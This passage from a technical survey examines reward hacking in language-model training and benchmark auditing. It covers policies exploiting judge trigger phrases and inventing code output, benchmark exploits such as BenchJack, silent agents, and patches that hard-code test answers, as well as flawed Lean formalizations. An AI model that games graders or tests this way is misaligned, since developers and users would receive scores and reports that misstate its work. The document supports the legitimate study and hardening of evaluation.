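Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same kind of divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

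They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started. Two simple curves fitted the results:

Best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The constant α describes the early gain and β the later decay, and both depend on the size of the reward model. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 5, and the gain is gone by d = 10. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

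These curves suggest stopping training at the peak. That requires a trusted measure of true quality, and the smaller model's score can't be used to find the peak because it is still rising there. The later runs with yes-or-no judges also gave less warning than a smooth curve would. In Huang and colleagues' run, reward and accuracy moved together for hundreds of iterations before they diverged.

The gold judge, used as the trusted measure, can also fail. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies exploited every judge that gave a verdict without reasoning, whatever the judge's size. Policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write text that fooled the gold judge as well. These policies won 89.6% of comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark scored by a language model. If the gold judge shares the training judge's weaknesses, both scores can rise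 while the work gets no better.

### Random errors and the factor J

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, which depend only on whether the answer is right, from systematic errors, which depend on some other property of the question or answer, such as a keyword.

The factor by which random errors scale the training signal is called J. It is a correct answer's chance of earning a reward minus a wrong answer's:

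J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Rate or Fate?* that when GRPO trains on such rewards, a correct answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's, on average, by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Correct answers therefore become more common if J is positive, show no systematic change if J is zero, and give way to wrong ones if J is negative. A programming experiment with Qwen-2.5-3B showed the predicted switch at J = 0.

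Suppose a judge reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, so J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4, or 0.2. If half of the policy's answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the gap in advantage is 0.4. A perfect judge would give a gap of 2, so training with the noisy judge still moves in the right direction, but at a fifth of the speed.

In this model, noise changes how fast a policy learns but not how good it eventually becomes. Real training stops before the policy gets that far. In the same experiments, Gupta and Joshi found that false accepts did more harm than false rejects at J = 0.3. The policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 without errors.

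### Training with 40% of rewards reversed

The best-known evidence that training tolerates errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They reversed the rewards for a share of the questions and trained with PPO, an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group. With 40% of the questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, according to Gupta and Joshi. With clean rewards it reached 75.85%. With 50% of the questions reversed, where J is zero, it did not learn.

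The result does not hold for every model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the questions reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning at worst. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such differences to how good the model already is at the task. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-7B still performed reasonably well in mathematics with uninformative rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B did not improve meaningfully.

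*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also notes that methods using noisy or random rewards worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Llama and OLMo, and suggests that Qwen2.5 may have seen the test questions in training. Gupta and Joshi report that the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In another study they cite, purely random rewards raised the same Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

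If random rewards can produce most of the improvement, good results with 40% of the rewards reversed may come more from what the model already knew than from the training method. The rewards clearly made some difference in Lv and colleagues' runs, since training failed when 50% were reversed. But 40% is not a safe error rate for other models, or for errors that follow a pattern.

### One word that ruins training

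Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise exact checker. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because an exact checker was available, they could track both the reward and the true accuracy. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using groups of four, and tested each on 500 new problems. The table gives the share of correct answers.

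| Errors in the checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

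Qwen3 scored about three points lower when the checker used in training accepted a random half of all wrong answers, and it ended up worse than before training when the checker accepted one particular word.

The factor J does not predict this collapse. The checker with the "python" error never rejected a correct answer, so J was 1 minus the false-accept rate and could not fall below zero. Under the theory for random errors, training would at worst have made no progress. That theory treats all wrong answers alike, but the planted error favoured answers written in a particular way.

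The two words had different effects because the model learned a different way of answering with each. It put "Certainly" at the start of its answer and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote a piece of code and made up the output as if it had run the code. For the sum above it gave −33.054, when the answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measured this with a "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage that an exact checker would give to the responses containing the trigger. It is positive if those responses are better than the rest of their groups. They repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers. These four cover the main outcomes:

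| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases are about equally strong signs of a bad response, but at the start the model wrote one of them twice as often as the other. Training against a judge that rewarded "let me verify" went almost as well as training with an exact checker, because correct answers earned rewards faster than the phrase could spread. When the judge rewarded "reason step by", a phrase from the instructions, the model ended up repeatedly copying its instructions without answering. Pupils on Edgenuity had likewise earned full marks by copying out the question.

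A checker with a lower error rate can do more harm. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the policies ended up less accurate than when it accepted them on both sides, even though it passed fewer wrong answers. A one-sided error probably trains the policy to give answers that are too high or too low.

Systematic false rejects were much less harmful, because the policy can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3 exploited a flaw in the language detector by repeating English words.

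The collapse with "python" recurred across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. It did not occur with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that never wrote the word during training and so never earned a reward for it. Nor did it occur when the checker accepted the word only half the time. A weakness in the judge therefore matters only if the model being trained writes the trigger often and reliably enough gets rewarded for it.

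### Which weakness a policy exploits first

Lyu and colleagues used exposure to predict which pattern a policy would exploit first. A pattern's exposure is its frequency multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate for it. Each training step used 256 responses, so multiplying a pattern's exposure by 256 gives the expected number of rewards for that pattern per step.

One comparison involved a judge, Qwen2.5-7B, that accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. Suppose the policy writes "{" in 2% of its responses and "Thought process:" in 0.5%:

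| | "{" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per step (of 256) | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Share accepted | 69% | 86% |
| Exposure (rewards per step) | 3.5 | 1.1 |

The judge is easier to fool with "Thought process:", but the policy initially gets three times as many rewards from "{", so "{" should spread first. The 2% and 0.5% are illustrative. In the two real runs with this judge, the policy wrote "{" several times as often as "Thought process:" and exploited it first.

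The main experiment by Lyu and colleagues had 36 runs. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, two levels of difficulty and three random seeds, nine tested three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls. Every run trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for 300 steps on maths problems in groups of eight. An exact checker, which gave no reward, recorded which wrong answers the judge accepted. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of all test outputs that were accepted wrong answers of that pattern rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next check.

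The policy rarely wrote the 14 patterns on its own, so the researchers trained it to write them before reinforcement learning. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced about a quarter with the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated between seeds. This let the researchers vary how often the policy wrote a pattern while the judge's weakness to it stayed the same.

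In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of how often the judge accepts a pattern and how often the policy writes it. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in six of the runs and the one the policy wrote most often in two. In five runs it was neither. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation.

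Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. A pattern received between 234 and 804 rewards before it counted as exploited, and doubling its exposure roughly halved the steps this took. At 3.5 rewards per step, that would take 67 to 230 steps. In practice it takes fewer, because the rate rises as the pattern spreads.

These results help explain why Huang and colleagues' more accurate judge was the one that failed. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against that judge and against the original model it was trained from. The trained judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the trained judge with all three seeds and the original with only one.

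All 12 cases of exploitation involved hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight tries before training. On easy problems, even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones. The formula for groups of eight therefore gives an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one.

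A second reason is that a pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. If the judge accepts "{" 63% of the time, answering "{" is better than a real attempt when real attempts succeed a fifth of the time, but has no advantage when they succeed nearly two thirds of the time. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

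Exposure before training predicts less well what happens after the first exploit. Four runs were designed so that the policy produced one pattern more often but the judge accepted another more often. By step 300, the pattern the judge accepted more often had taken over in three of them. Once nearly every answer in a group is an exploit, exploits are compared mainly with each other, and training reinforces the one the judge accepts more often. For the same reason, blocking one pattern by rule can let another take its place.

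Because the patterns were planted, these runs are limited evidence about ordinary training. None of the three control runs, whose policies had no planted patterns, showed any exploitation, but all three matching runs with planted patterns did. Before any planting, the policy wrote the patterns so rarely that even a judge that accepted every one would have given about eight rewards over 300 steps, while the quickest exploit needed 234.

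A quarter of the fine-tuning examples is a large share, so Lyu and colleagues also ran six tests with just two patterns planted, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They recorded their predictions before training, and those based on exposure correctly identified the first exploited pattern in all six tests. The 12 main cases still come from only three fine-tuned starting points of one small model, and the detectors covered only patterns already on the list.

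Zhao's and Huang's policies, in contrast, found their exploits without having them planted. Huang and colleagues' policy was a larger base model that had not been tuned to follow instructions, and it trained for more than 450 iterations. It may have produced stray symbols more often at the start, or had more time to find them. Neither team reported how often its policy wrote the winning pattern before training, so nobody can check whether that frequency would have predicted the two collapses.

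## Audits of test suites, benchmarks and proof checkers

Test suites and proof checkers apply fixed rules, so they normally give the same submission the same verdict, and the comparison they make is correct. They can still accept worthless work because they check only a proxy for what their owner wants. Auditors often look for such failures by submitting work they know is worthless.

### A function that passes both of its tests

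Suppose a programmer asks for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and writes two tests. For 2 and 9 it should return 9, and for 6 and 4 it should return 6. Someone submits a function that passes both tests by returning 9 if the first number is 2, and 6 otherwise.

| Input | Right answer | Function returns | In the test suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 | 9 | 9 | yes |
| 6, 4 | 6 | 6 | yes |
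| 2, 3 | 3 | 9 | no |
| 100, 50 | 100 | 6 | no |

The suite correctly reports that the function passes both tests, but those tests check only two pairs, and the programmer wanted a function that works for every pair. The function is right for 11 of the 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 100, and anyone who can follow its two rules would reject it.

A third test could catch this function, but a function with three stored answers would pass all three. If the author knows the tests, a function can pass any fixed list of them by storing the answers. More tests do help catch honest mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, which lowered models' pass rates by as much as 28.9%.

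In one logic benchmark, a model has to find a rule that explains some labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the answer reproduces the labels. Models trained on rewards from this kind of checker learned to list the labels one by one without stating any rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

### Agents that do nothing

τ-bench is a benchmark for customer-service agents that can look up and change records in a database. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer and has to follow a written policy. The grader compares the final state of the database with the expected one. For some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for a required piece of text.

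Suppose a customer wants a refund for a non-refundable flight. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged, so it gets full marks. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that a do-nothing agent passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that output all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because it also satisfied tasks whose required text was as short as "4".

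A customer would notice at once that the silent agent had not answered. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the silent agent, so it must have failed some of the tasks that required no change to the database. It could have earned that score without completing any of the other 31 tasks.

Several teams have since corrected the benchmark, raising some scores and lowering others. *J-tau* (2026), which describes a Japanese version, rescored the original, counting empty and malformed outputs as failures. The scores of small models such as Qwen3.5-4B dropped substantially. Strong models scored substantially higher on the tasks the team had repaired, because some of the originals had been impossible to pass. Under the new scoring rule, an agent that replied "Hello" and did nothing else would presumably still pass the refund task.

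*SABER* (2025) had already introduced a corrected version of both domains. Its audit found contradictory booking policies, and instructions such as "pay with the credit card" for a customer with several cards. Princeton's agent leaderboard lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks (on its page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*) and uses the other 26 for its main results. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an agent that does nothing would pass 5 of the 115 retail tasks, slightly fewer than the roughly seven implied by Zhu and colleagues' figure of 6%.

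A language-model grader can have the same weakness. In WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, the right answer to some tasks is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the grader accepted empty replies to these tasks.

### Full marks without attempting the tasks

Wang, Li and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, look for weaknesses in the scoring and construct a submission that exploits them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* reports the results of running it on ten popular benchmarks for software engineering, web navigation, desktop computing and terminal work. BenchJack found 219 separate flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task.

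Some of the benchmarks left the correct answers where the agent could access them. Others let the agent change the environment that produced the test results, so the grader recorded false passes. Anyone who opened such a submission would see that it contained no solution, but people who use a benchmark normally see only the score.

The study measures a worst case because BenchJack searched for exploits with full knowledge of the scoring code, although the finished submission could use only information and actions available to a model under test. The study does not measure how often agents cheat in this way, but some do. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on the benchmark SWE-bench. The model had obtained about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' own history. When Wang's team used BenchJack to repair four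 of the benchmarks, the share of tasks BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly all to under 10%, though a different attacker might find more.

A grader can also give undeserved credit with no attacker involved. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, a broken set-up left the grader without its reference answer. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the task's pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the maintainers repaired it. The largest changes in that round of repairs were increases, and one task's pass rate rose from 5% to 80%.

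### Wrong patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the project's code and writes a patch, which the benchmark accepts if it passes a set of tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that an attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passes on 22.4% of sampled tasks. The paper's first version reported 14 of 49 tasks, or 28.6%, before Rajan corrected the figure. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives the earlier result as 28.5%.

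The attacker, a language model called Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and had to write patches that would pass without solving the problem. For the corrected version of the audit, Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were the reference fix or trivial rewordings of it, so the first version had counted correct patches as wrong.

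Rajan also tried a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the reference fix. The table gives the share of the 49 tasks that accepted a patch behaving differently from the reference. The last column counts only differences on a case the issue mentions. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

| Attacker | Differs on any input tried | Differs on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
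| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, reference fix withheld | 32.0% | 10.2% |

These percentages depend on the attacker as much as on the tests. The middle column may include valid alternative fixes, so the last column is a more reliable measure of real errors. The sample is also small and comes from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

Some of the accepted patches hard-coded what the tests checked for. One returned fixed text, and another applied its settings only to the exact file names in the test. A person who read Sonnet 4's passing patches labelled them as hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). This is the closest figure to a rate of obvious defects, although it comes from a reader who needed to understand Python, not from an untrained panel.

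Newer benchmarks have similar gaps. In SWE-bench Pro V2, which its maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing, Rajan found hacks that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One task called for a program to rewrite database queries, and the hack was a table of the 16 tested queries. Graders of scientific results did better. An attacking agent passed none of 61 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, and when Rajan corrupted the reference outputs of 40 tasks, 35 graders accepted nothing clearly wrong. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the minimum in each table, and gave full marks when the locations of the optimum read "not a number".

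Auditors can find other gaps by removing parts of a correct patch. *Veritas* (2026) removed one block of changes at a time from the reference fixes in DeepSWE, whose tests it calls the strongest official ones it examined. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete fix still got full marks. Rajan had attacked the same benchmark and found hacks on only 9 of 112 tasks. Few people unfamiliar with the program would notice a missing block.

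### How many submitted patches are wrong

Estimates of how many ordinary submissions wrongly pass, as opposed to auditors' attacks, depend heavily on what counts as wrong. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran patches from the 30 leading agents. About one in five patches that had passed failed the new tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. An earlier study of three systems, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), had put the share of incorrect patches at 7.8%.

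Rajan also examined a set of recorded attempts that SWE-smith, a project for training coding agents, had kept because they passed their tests, and a set of passing patches from DeepSWE's public leaderboard.

| Passing patches | What counted as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 11,041 from leading agents (Yu and colleagues) | Fails strengthened tests | 19.8% |
| 873 from training data (Rajan) | Differs from the reference on a case in the issue | 19.4% |
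| The same 873 | Differs, and a model reviewer calls the fix wrong | 6.9% |
| 1,344 from the DeepSWE leaderboard (Rajan) | Differs on a stated requirement, and three model reviews call it wrong | 0.9% |

The second and third rows cover the same patches. Most of the 169 that differed from the reference did so harmlessly, for example by listing results in another order, and the reviewer called only 60 wrong. Yu and colleagues' figure may also include some valid patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks initially required details specific to the reference fix. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before counting, but their result still depends on the assumptions in the remaining tests. Rajan's 0.9% is probably too low, since a patch counted only if it failed every stage of review.

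One wrong fix in the SWE-smith data made an exception for the exact item the test checks. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table. These were recorded attempts at the tasks, not attacks an auditor had commissioned, and developers had used them to train a model.

Weak tests are only one kind of fault, and may not be the most common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewing engineers' most common complaint was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. An automated review put that share at 4.1%. Other tasks had tests that checked for unstated details, or instructions that left out or contradicted what the tests required.

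Researchers citing audits sometimes confuse tests that accept incorrect solutions with tests that reject correct ones. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass the tests, but Rajan reports that the audit found tests rejecting correct solutions in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks.

### Patches that only a maintainer would reject

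Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, may reject a patch even if it fixes the bug. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches that five models had written. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only about 68% of them.

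METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The rejection of half the patches therefore does not mean that half were wrong. Anyone who can run the program could discover the first kind of fault by trying the case in the issue. Finding broken code elsewhere takes more knowledge of the project, and style is largely for maintainers to judge. Many patches that failed the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed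 only on code quality with Claude 4 Opus.

Zhu and colleagues give an example of a fault that is not obvious but doesn't take an expert to understand. A plotting library failed to fit a curve when some data were missing. The test blanked out both coordinates of the same points. The accepted patch dropped missing values from each coordinate separately, so it passed the test but stopped with an error when the two coordinates had different numbers of values left. The patch looks reasonable, but a user would discover the fault on the first data set with a single missing value.

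The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and the models had one attempt and could not respond to comments. The newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems, so the result is better evidence about what passing tests means than about what current models can do.

### Proofs of something other than the intended theorem

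Before the proof checker Lean can check a proof, someone has to translate the original problem into a formal statement. Lean's core program, the kernel, verifies every step of the proof but has no access to the original problem, so it cannot check the translation.

Small choices in translating a claim into Lean can change its meaning. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and 2 − 3 is defined as 0. The claim that a − b is never negative is false for integers, but Lean will accept a proof of it if the translator declares a and b as natural numbers. The same mistake can make a true claim unprovable. For integers, a − b = 0 implies a = b, but this fails for Lean's natural numbers because 2 − 3 = 0.

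A translator can also write conditions that nothing satisfies. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found an example in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. One statement required that no number smaller than N be a period of a given sequence, but Lean could easily prove that some smaller number, presumably zero, was a period. The conditions therefore contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, the theorem had a trivial proof that used no combinatorics.

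Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 10,318 statements from five benchmarks in 13 released versions. The checks produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, for example about a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, and some are false alarms. For 398 mechanically proven issues, the checks produced a formal certificate that a statement is unprovable or that its conditions are impossible to meet. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites both figures correctly, but neither is a count of distinct faulty problems, because the same problem can appear in several versions. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398 issues, and the checks flagged 199 axioms there, which are statements that a prover can cite without proving them.

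Many of these faults lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 statements with proven faults. Neither solved any, since the statements were unprovable, but after correction one solved three and the other solved two. Scores rise when a translation is weaker than the original. When other researchers repaired such statements in the benchmark ProofNet, provers' pass rates fell. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are sound.

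In 2025, Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, proved the formal statement of Problem 124 in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the statement was weaker than what Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until the system found a trivial proof. The proof was valid, so the kernel was right to accept it, but it did not answer Erdős's question.

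A proof checker can also wrongly accept a proof after the translation. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success although the kernel had not verified the theorem in the usual way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug.

An untrained reader would catch hardly any of these mismatches, and experts miss them too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 theorems by hand and reviewed the results. AI models then audited the statements and found translation mistakes in 11 and, in seven more, a missing assumption in the published theorem itself. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of such mistakes by October 2026.

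## Studies of how far automated judges agree with people

A language-model grader, unlike a test suite or a formal statement, has no rules that auditors can read for gaps, so its developers usually compare its verdicts with people's on a sample of answers. Several of the graders that accepted colons and blank spaces had done well in such comparisons.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Suppose a person marks 1,000 answers and finds half of them correct. The judge disagrees on 35, split almost evenly between the two kinds of error:

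| | Person: correct | Person: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 482 | 17 | 499 |
| Judge rejects | 18 | 483 | 501 |

They agree on 965 answers, or 96.5%. But a judge that tossed a coin would also agree with the person about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two markers would agree if they kept their own proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. Here it is 0.5 × 0.499 + 0.5 × 0.501, or 0.5, so kappa is (0.965 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.93.

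The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 950 of the 1,000 answers were correct, a judge that accepted everything would agree with the person 95% of the time and have a kappa of zero. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), some measures also had a kappa of zero because one rater had given every response the same label, so the researchers looked at the individual disagreements as well.

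When exactly half the answers are correct, kappa equals J, the factor by which random errors scale the training signal. In the example, J is 1 − 17/500 − 18/500, which is again 0.93. A high kappa is therefore good evidence that random errors will hardly slow training, but much weaker evidence about errors that depend on a pattern in the answer.

### High agreement and an absurd weakness

Huang and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.93 between GPT-4o and people. Two people marked 1,000 answers, 200 from each of five question sets, and kappa ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 across the sets. Zhao and colleagues found a kappa of 0.90 on their own sample of 500 answers. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' master-key tests, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 53.6% of the questions in GSM8K.

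Both results can be true because the samples used to measure agreement consisted of ordinary answers, and ordinary models nearly always attempt the question. Of the responses Lyu and colleagues collected before training, only about one in 9,200 matched a meaningless pattern. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no such response.

Adding a few such answers would not make the problem obvious either. Suppose the experimenters replaced 50 of the 1,000 answers in the example with "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the judge accepted 27 of them. Kappa would fall only from 0.93 to about 0.88, which is still high enough for the judge to seem good. To reveal the weakness, the experimenters would have to report the acceptance rate for that sentence separately.

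Kappa is also a poor guide to which judge is safer. Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa with people only 0.02 below GPT-4o's, but it accepted 66.8% of the master keys, while GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B had a lower kappa than either, at 0.80, but accepted only 12.6%.

### What a clean sample can rule out

A judge that rejects all 1,000 bad answers in a test may still accept some others. If its true false-accept rate is r, the chance of rejecting all 1,000 is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is 0.3%. At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with any rate up to 0.3%.

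A training run needs far more verdicts than that. Each run by Lyu and colleagues had 300 steps of 256 responses, or 76,800 in total. A false-accept rate of 0.3% would mean about 230 rewarded errors if all the responses were bad, and about 115 if half were. Those 230 rewards would probably do little harm if they were spread over many kinds of mistake. But they might be enough to establish a single pattern if they all went to it, since the quickest exploit in those runs took hold after 234 rewards. The judge would have to reject about 230,000 bad answers without a mistake to bring the upper limit down to one rewarded error per run.

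Many agreement studies are much smaller. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, six people labelled 30 responses each. They agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71) and with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The researchers concluded that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But the first figure is based on 180 comparisons and the second on 90, so their margins of error are at least five and six percentage points, and the judge could be noticeably worse than a person.

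### Agreement depends on what is judged

Newer models can agree closely with people on ordinary answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three graduate annotators and GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers from four models into three categories. Agreement was 90% to 93%, with a kappa between 0.82 and 0.88. GPT-5.6 Sol rated more answers complete than the annotators did for all four models, by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. The gap was largest for its own answers, but the differences are too small to establish that it favours them, and they did not change the ranking.

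A judge can agree well with people overall but poorly on a particular criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three models had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

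In *KoAGE* (2026), a test of how well models understand new Korean words, agreement (kappa) was 0.85 for answers based on the word alone and 0.57 for definitions that took its usage into account. The study also suggests that prepared test items can overstate a judge's accuracy. Candidate judges correctly graded 96% to 97% of 566 items with known verdicts, most of which were deliberately wrong answers. On real model outputs, the chosen judge agreed with a person 89.3% of the time about whether an answer was exactly right.

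The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies. Claude Opus 4.6 also reached 0.78 when it checked unaltered medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. A study that sampled only unaltered concepts would have missed this drop in agreement on the faulty items a checker is meant to catch.

A judge's kappa also has to be compared with how well people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with five experts. On one question, whether a model had recalled a law from memory, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.77. Kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, so a higher figure for the judge would have meant little.

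### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

Agreement can also change when a different model writes the answers, even if the questions and the judge stay the same. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and then check one another's solutions without a reference answer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the other checkers showed the same trend, as did tests on general knowledge and on reasoning in words.

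The researchers attribute this to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a checker can notice without solving the problem. A strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. A separate language model checked the solutions and found fewer surface errors in those from stronger models.

Kappa could be much lower on solutions from a stronger model. If half of the solutions were correct and Qwen2.5-72B accepted all the correct ones, its kappa would be 0.68 on the weaker model's solutions and 0.17 on the stronger model's. An agreement study that uses last year's model may therefore be a poor guide to how the judge will do with this year's. Kappa could also fall within a single training run, as the policy improves.

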